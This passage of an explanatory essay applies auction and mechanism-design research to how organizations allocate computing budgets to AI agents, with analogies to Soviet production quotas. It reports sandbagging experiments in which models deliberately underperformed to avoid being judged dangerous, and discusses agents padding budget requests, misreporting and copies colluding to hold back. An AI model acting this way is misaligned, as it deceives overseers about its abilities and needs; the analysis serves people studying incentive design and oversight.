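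H × √T

The seller starts with a high price and lowers it slightly after each refusal until the buyer accepts. If H is 10 and the item is worth 80 cents, the detailed formula guarantees that the seller loses at most about 40 percent of the possible revenue over 10,000 rounds, and about 4 percent over a million.

A second method works for a buyer whose value varies from round to round. The seller tries each price many times, then charges the most profitable one for the rest of the phase. The buyer can lower the later price by refusing offers during the trial, but the longer the trial, the more the buyer loses by refusing fair prices. Apart from logarithmic factors, the regret grows no faster than T^c + H^(1/c), where the seller chooses c between 0 and 1.

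No pricing method can protect the seller from a completely patient buyer. Amin and colleagues proved that every method has a regret of at least H/12 against some buyer. The table shows this minimum for 10,000 rounds, when an item is worth at most $1.

| Value today of $1 in the next round | Buyer's horizon H | Minimum loss against some buyer |
|---|---|---|
| 90 cents | 10 | $0.83 |
| 99 cents | 100 | $8 |
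| 99.9 cents | 1,000 | $83 |
| 99.99 cents | 6,321 | $527 |
| $1 | 10,000 | $833 |

In the last row, the seller loses at least 8 cents a round on average, and more rounds do not help. The proof treats the whole series of rounds as a single sale. The buyer knows the seller's method, so she can work out in advance which prices she will face if she acts as if she values the item at 80 cents, 40 cents or any other amount. She is therefore choosing from a menu, as in a one-time sale. No such menu can capture nearly the full value from every possible buyer, because buyers with high values can choose the terms meant for those with low ones. A seller could learn a patient buyer's values by offering random prices, but he would lose that advantage once he used what he learned to set later prices.

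Later work greatly reduced the loss against impatient buyers. Mohri and Muñoz Medina (2014), in *Revenue Optimization in Posted-Price Auctions with Strategic Buyers*, showed that a seller who keeps lowering his price until the buyer accepts cannot rule out a regret of order √T, even if the buyer is honest. Their own method searches faster but repeats a refused price several times before lowering it.

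In the example, suppose the buyer has to refuse 50 cents 12 times before the price falls. If she values money in the next round at 80 percent of its face value, everything she could gain after the price falls is worth less than 30 cents today, so she does better to accept the first offer. If she values it at 99 percent, the price would have to hold through about 560 refusals to guarantee the same result.

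For a buyer with a fixed value, Mohri and Muñoz Medina reduced the growth of regret to about log T × log log T. In *On consistency of optimal pricing algorithms in repeated posted-price auctions*, Drutsa (2017) achieved log log T with a method that never lowers its price. No method can achieve slower growth, because even an honest buyer causes regret that grows at this rate. When T is a million rounds, √T is 1,000, log T × log log T is about 36, and log log T is less than 3. Actual losses also depend on the buyer's patience, and all these guarantees require her to discount the future.

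Vanunts and Drutsa (2018), in *Optimal Pricing in Repeated Posted-Price Auctions*, proved that if the buyer and seller are equally patient and the seller knows how likely each possible value of the item to the buyer is, one fixed price earns the seller as much on average as any method that responds to the buyer's choices. The seller can do equally well by demanding a single payment at the start for all the items.

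An allocator that raises quotas after good results is like the seller, and an agent that does less than it can is like a buyer who refuses a fair price. The comparison is imperfect because the seller wants the buyer's money, while the allocator wants useful work and may not mind leaving an agent an easy quota. *Learning to Lead* (2025) examines a more general case, in which a far-sighted agent both makes a report and chooses an action. It compares the principal's reward with what the principal would get if the agent considered only the current round.

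### Sharing GPUs among agents that plan ahead

*Efficiency, Feasibility, and Incentive-Awareness in Constrained Online Resource Allocation* (Dai, Golrezaei and Jaillet, 2025) examines a problem closer to computing budgets. One example is a research platform that must share GPUs, the chips that do most AI computation, within limits on energy and money. In each round, every agent reports how much it values the resource, and a planner gives it to one of them.

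The usual method is to set an internal price for each scarce input, raising it when agents use the input too quickly and lowering it when they use less. This works well if reports are honest, but Dai and colleagues show that agents can manipulate it. For example, an agent can use less now so that the price is lower when it needs more.

In the revised method, the winner pays for the scarce inputs it uses, plus an amount based on the next-best report, so it gains nothing within the round by lying. Prices stay fixed for a whole block of rounds, so a lie can affect them only in the next block. If a block lasts 100 rounds and an agent values each round at 95 percent of the one before, then at the start of a block it values a gain in the next block at less than 1 percent of its face value. An agent that lies near the end of a block would benefit sooner, but one round has little effect on a price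 based on the whole block.

The third change is an occasional random test, so that any lie carries some immediate risk. The planner picks an agent and a price at random, and the agent has to buy if its reported value is at least that high. Suppose a GPU hour is worth 50 cents to an agent. If it reports 80 cents, it may have to pay 70. If it reports 30, it may miss an hour it could have had for 40.

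In theory, these three changes allow nearly honest reporting, but fixing prices for a whole block slows the planner's learning. Apart from logarithmic factors, the loss can then grow as fast as T^(2/3), compared with √T when agents are honest from the start. Dai and colleagues close almost all of this gap by also having the planner predict how much agents will use at given prices when setting each block's prices, instead of only reacting to past use. But the planner must be able to commit fully to the rules, and agents must discount the future and value whatever they pay with. An allocator could charge in credits that buy computing power later, but the charge would not deter an agent with no use for credits.

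Dai and colleagues also ran simulations with agents that learned by trial and error which reports earned them the most. Under the usual method, the agents learned to misreport without being programmed to, and the resource often went to the wrong one. Under the new method, their reports were nearly honest. This is the best available evidence that training can lead agents to misreport. However, these agents were small programs that only chose a number and learned within the game. Language models have much broader training, most of which has nothing to do with budgets.

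### What language models have done so far

No known study gives language-model agents computing budgets that depend on their earlier use or results and then tests whether they hold back, waste tokens or overclaim. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the cost of running agents, lists adjustable token budgets and dynamic markets among the directions for future work. Existing experiments each cover part of the problem.

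*Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?* tests whether coding agents behave differently when they know their token limit. The researchers set the limits using separate tasks, so the number of tokens an agent used in the experiment could not change its later limit. This design can show how a limit affects work within one period, but not whether agents respond to a ratchet.

*Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) reports tests of language models in bargaining and in an auction where an honest bid is always best. The highest bidder pays the second-highest bid, so an agent that values an item at 80 cents when the next bid is 60 pays 60 whether it bids 70, 80 or 100. Whether an agent bid truthfully depended on the model. An allocator therefore cannot assume that agents will be honest just because honesty is in their interest, just as Soviet planners could not assume that every director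 understood the bonus formula.

In *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), language-model agents report how relevant they are to a task, and those with the highest reports win a limited number of places. The pump plants compete for steel in a similar way. The paper proposes combining a reward for accuracy with a version of the Groves payment, which accounts for the effect on others, and directly checking only some of the reports. This scheme addresses overclaiming, whereas the ratchet gives an agent a reason to look weaker than it is.

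Tests of deliberate underperformance, which researchers call sandbagging, come closer to the ratchet. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a skeptical review of research on AI "scheming", describes one such test. Researchers told a model that its goal was to advance mathematics, but that nobody would deploy it if it answered more than half the questions correctly. It scored lower than it did without this warning, and it wrote in its reasoning that it needed to underperform. The model had connected a good result now with a worse outcome later, as a director does when he stops at 1,020 pumps. But the researchers had given it both the goal and the threat, so the test does not show that it would have such a motive on its own.

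In *Propensities Please* (2026), researchers gave a model ordinary data-analysis questions with a note saying that they would treat a high score as a sign of dangerous ability. The model underperformed on 43 percent of the questions. After further training taught it that high scores really would count against it, the figure rose to 96 percent. The paper studies models that behave well mainly when they think someone is watching, so neither figure is an estimate for ordinary models. But the increase suggests that what a model has learned about the consequences of a good score can strongly affect how well it performs. An agent that has learned that good results lead to harder quotas might also underperform, but nobody appears to have tested this with a computing budget.

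### Promises written in code

A Soviet ministry could do little to convince directors that it would not change their targets. An organization running AI agents can write the allocator's rule into a program, show the program to the agents, and require several people to approve any change. Anyone with access to the records can then check each budget against the rule.

The organization can still rewrite the program, and once it knows which agents are strong, it has the same reason as a planner to set them harder quotas. A fixed rule also does not solve the problem if the rule responds to results. In the pricing model, the seller follows his announced method exactly, yet a patient buyer still defeats it. Agents are fully protected only if the code makes the allocator ignore what it learns about them. If the allocator has to respond to that information, it should do so very slowly.

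Unlike a human planner, who cannot forget at will, a program could also delete each agent's reports and results at the end of the period, so that it could not use them to set a harder quota. But deleting such records would make harmful behavior harder to find. According to Mint, every action by Anthropic's agents passes through a monitor before it takes effect, and a second system analyzes the agents' activity afterwards. A company could keep the records and deny the allocator access to them, but the agents would then have to trust that arrangement.

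An allocator can learn from experience and still give agents a reason to be honest within a single decision. *Strategyproof Deep Reinforcement Learning for Online Resource Allocation* (2026) relies on two conditions. Raising a report must never turn an acceptance into a refusal, and an accepted agent must pay the lowest value it could have reported and still been accepted. The agent then cannot gain by lying about its value. But the rule also uses earlier agents' reports, so if the same agent came back, its first report could affect its second price, and this might bring back the ratchet effect.

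Using customers' histories creates a similar risk. In *Optimal Repurchasing Contract Design for Efficient Utilization of Computing Resources* (2025), a provider offers to buy back GPU capacity that its customers have leased but are not using. Customers may hide how much is idle, so the provider designs a set of contracts under which they do best by reporting it truthfully. The paper suggests sorting customers into types using their past transactions. A customer who expects this has a reason to make those transactions misleading.

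### Checking what an agent needs

An allocator can count every token an agent uses, whereas Soviet planners often had to rely on the factory's own figures. But the count doesn't show how many of those tokens were wasted.

An allocator can estimate how many tokens a task needs by rerunning it with a fresh copy of the agent, whereas a Soviet ministry could not rerun a factory's year. Since token use varies so much, one rerun is not enough. Suppose a task is equally likely to take any amount from 100,000 to 3 million tokens. To estimate the average to within about 10 percent, the allocator would need nearly 120 runs, using about 180 million tokens. This makes sense for a type of task that agents perform thousands of times, but not for a single request.

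The allocator could save computing power by checking only some requests. *Non-Monetary Mechanism Design without Priors* (2025) studies a planner who cannot charge for a resource but can sometimes pay for an audit that reveals what the resource was worth to the agent that received it. The planner does not need to know in advance how valuable the resource usually is to each agent. Audits may suit computing budgets better than payments do, since an organization can audit an agent that has no use for money.

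Rerunning a task with a copy of the agent is less reliable for finding out how much the agent can achieve. If the copy also expects a good result to bring a harder quota, it may hold back, and the two low results will seem to confirm each other. The sandbagging experiments make this a reasonable concern. An allocator can reduce the risk by testing copies whose results won't affect a later quota, but only if the copies believe that they won't.

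Copies also complicate group targets, which restore most of the incentive to work only if the members do not collude. Ten copies of one agent might all hold back without communicating, because they would reason the same way from the same information. They will hold back if each acts for the benefit of the whole group, but will work almost as hard as they would without a ratchet if each considers only how its own output affects the group's quota.

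There is little evidence on which is more likely. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) lists protection against clones and collusion among the subjects of papers at a 2026 workshop on incentives and language models, but several of those papers were not yet public. In *Trilemma* (2026), five agents running on the same model have to settle a staffing question while some keep their reasons for avoiding a colleague confidential. Copies in such a setting can have different instructions and information, so they may not behave alike.

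### What could give an agent a stake in its next budget

An agent that does one task and then stops has no ratchet motive. Unlike a Soviet director, it has no salary, bonus or career, so a harder quota next month makes no difference to it. It may still waste tokens or forecast poorly, but changing how the allocator revises budgets would not help.

Training could create a stake if it rewards an agent's total results over several budget periods. Suppose an agent earns one point for each result above its quota, with no discounting, and λ is 0.4. An extra result in the first period earns one point and then raises the quota in every later period. What remains of the point after *n* periods is:

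(1 − λ)^(n − 1)

| Budget periods in each training run | Share of the first-period reward left at the end |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100 percent |
| 2 | 60 percent |
| 5 | 13 percent |
| 10 | 1 percent |

If producing the extra result takes tokens or other resources that the agent could have used for something else, training over ten periods will favor holding back in the first. Developers can avoid this by ending each training run before the next quota takes effect, or by keeping the quota fixed throughout the run. Neither is a complete safeguard, because the operator may later give the agent a memory and a months-long project.

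Instructions could give an agent a stake in how much computing power it gets, even without further training. An agent told to finish a large project may treat next month's computing power as something it needs for the job, and ask for more than it expects to use this month. It would then pad its request for the same reason as a director who wanted spare steel in case of late deliveries.

Selection could have a similar effect even if no agent plans ahead. Suppose a company bases budgets on past use and tries two versions of an agent. One stops when its work is done, and the other keeps running checks until its tokens run out. The second gets a larger budget the next month and does better on a difficult task, so the company keeps it. After several rounds, most of the company's agents may use up their budgets, although nobody rewarded them for doing so.

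Agents may also keep such habits after the rule changes. *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* (2025) studies how a principal can find out what learning agents want by paying them. A key obstacle it identifies is that the agents' learning methods do not forget. If an allocator stopped raising quotas, agents that had learned to hold back under the old rule might likewise change little at first.

In many organizations, a person rather than the agents will have a stake in how much computing power the agents get. A manager who will have to explain any delay may tell his team's agents to request generous budgets and leave nothing unused. The agents may follow these instructions and truthfully report how many tokens they used, but the allocator would still have the same problem with managers that the Soviet supply department had with directors.
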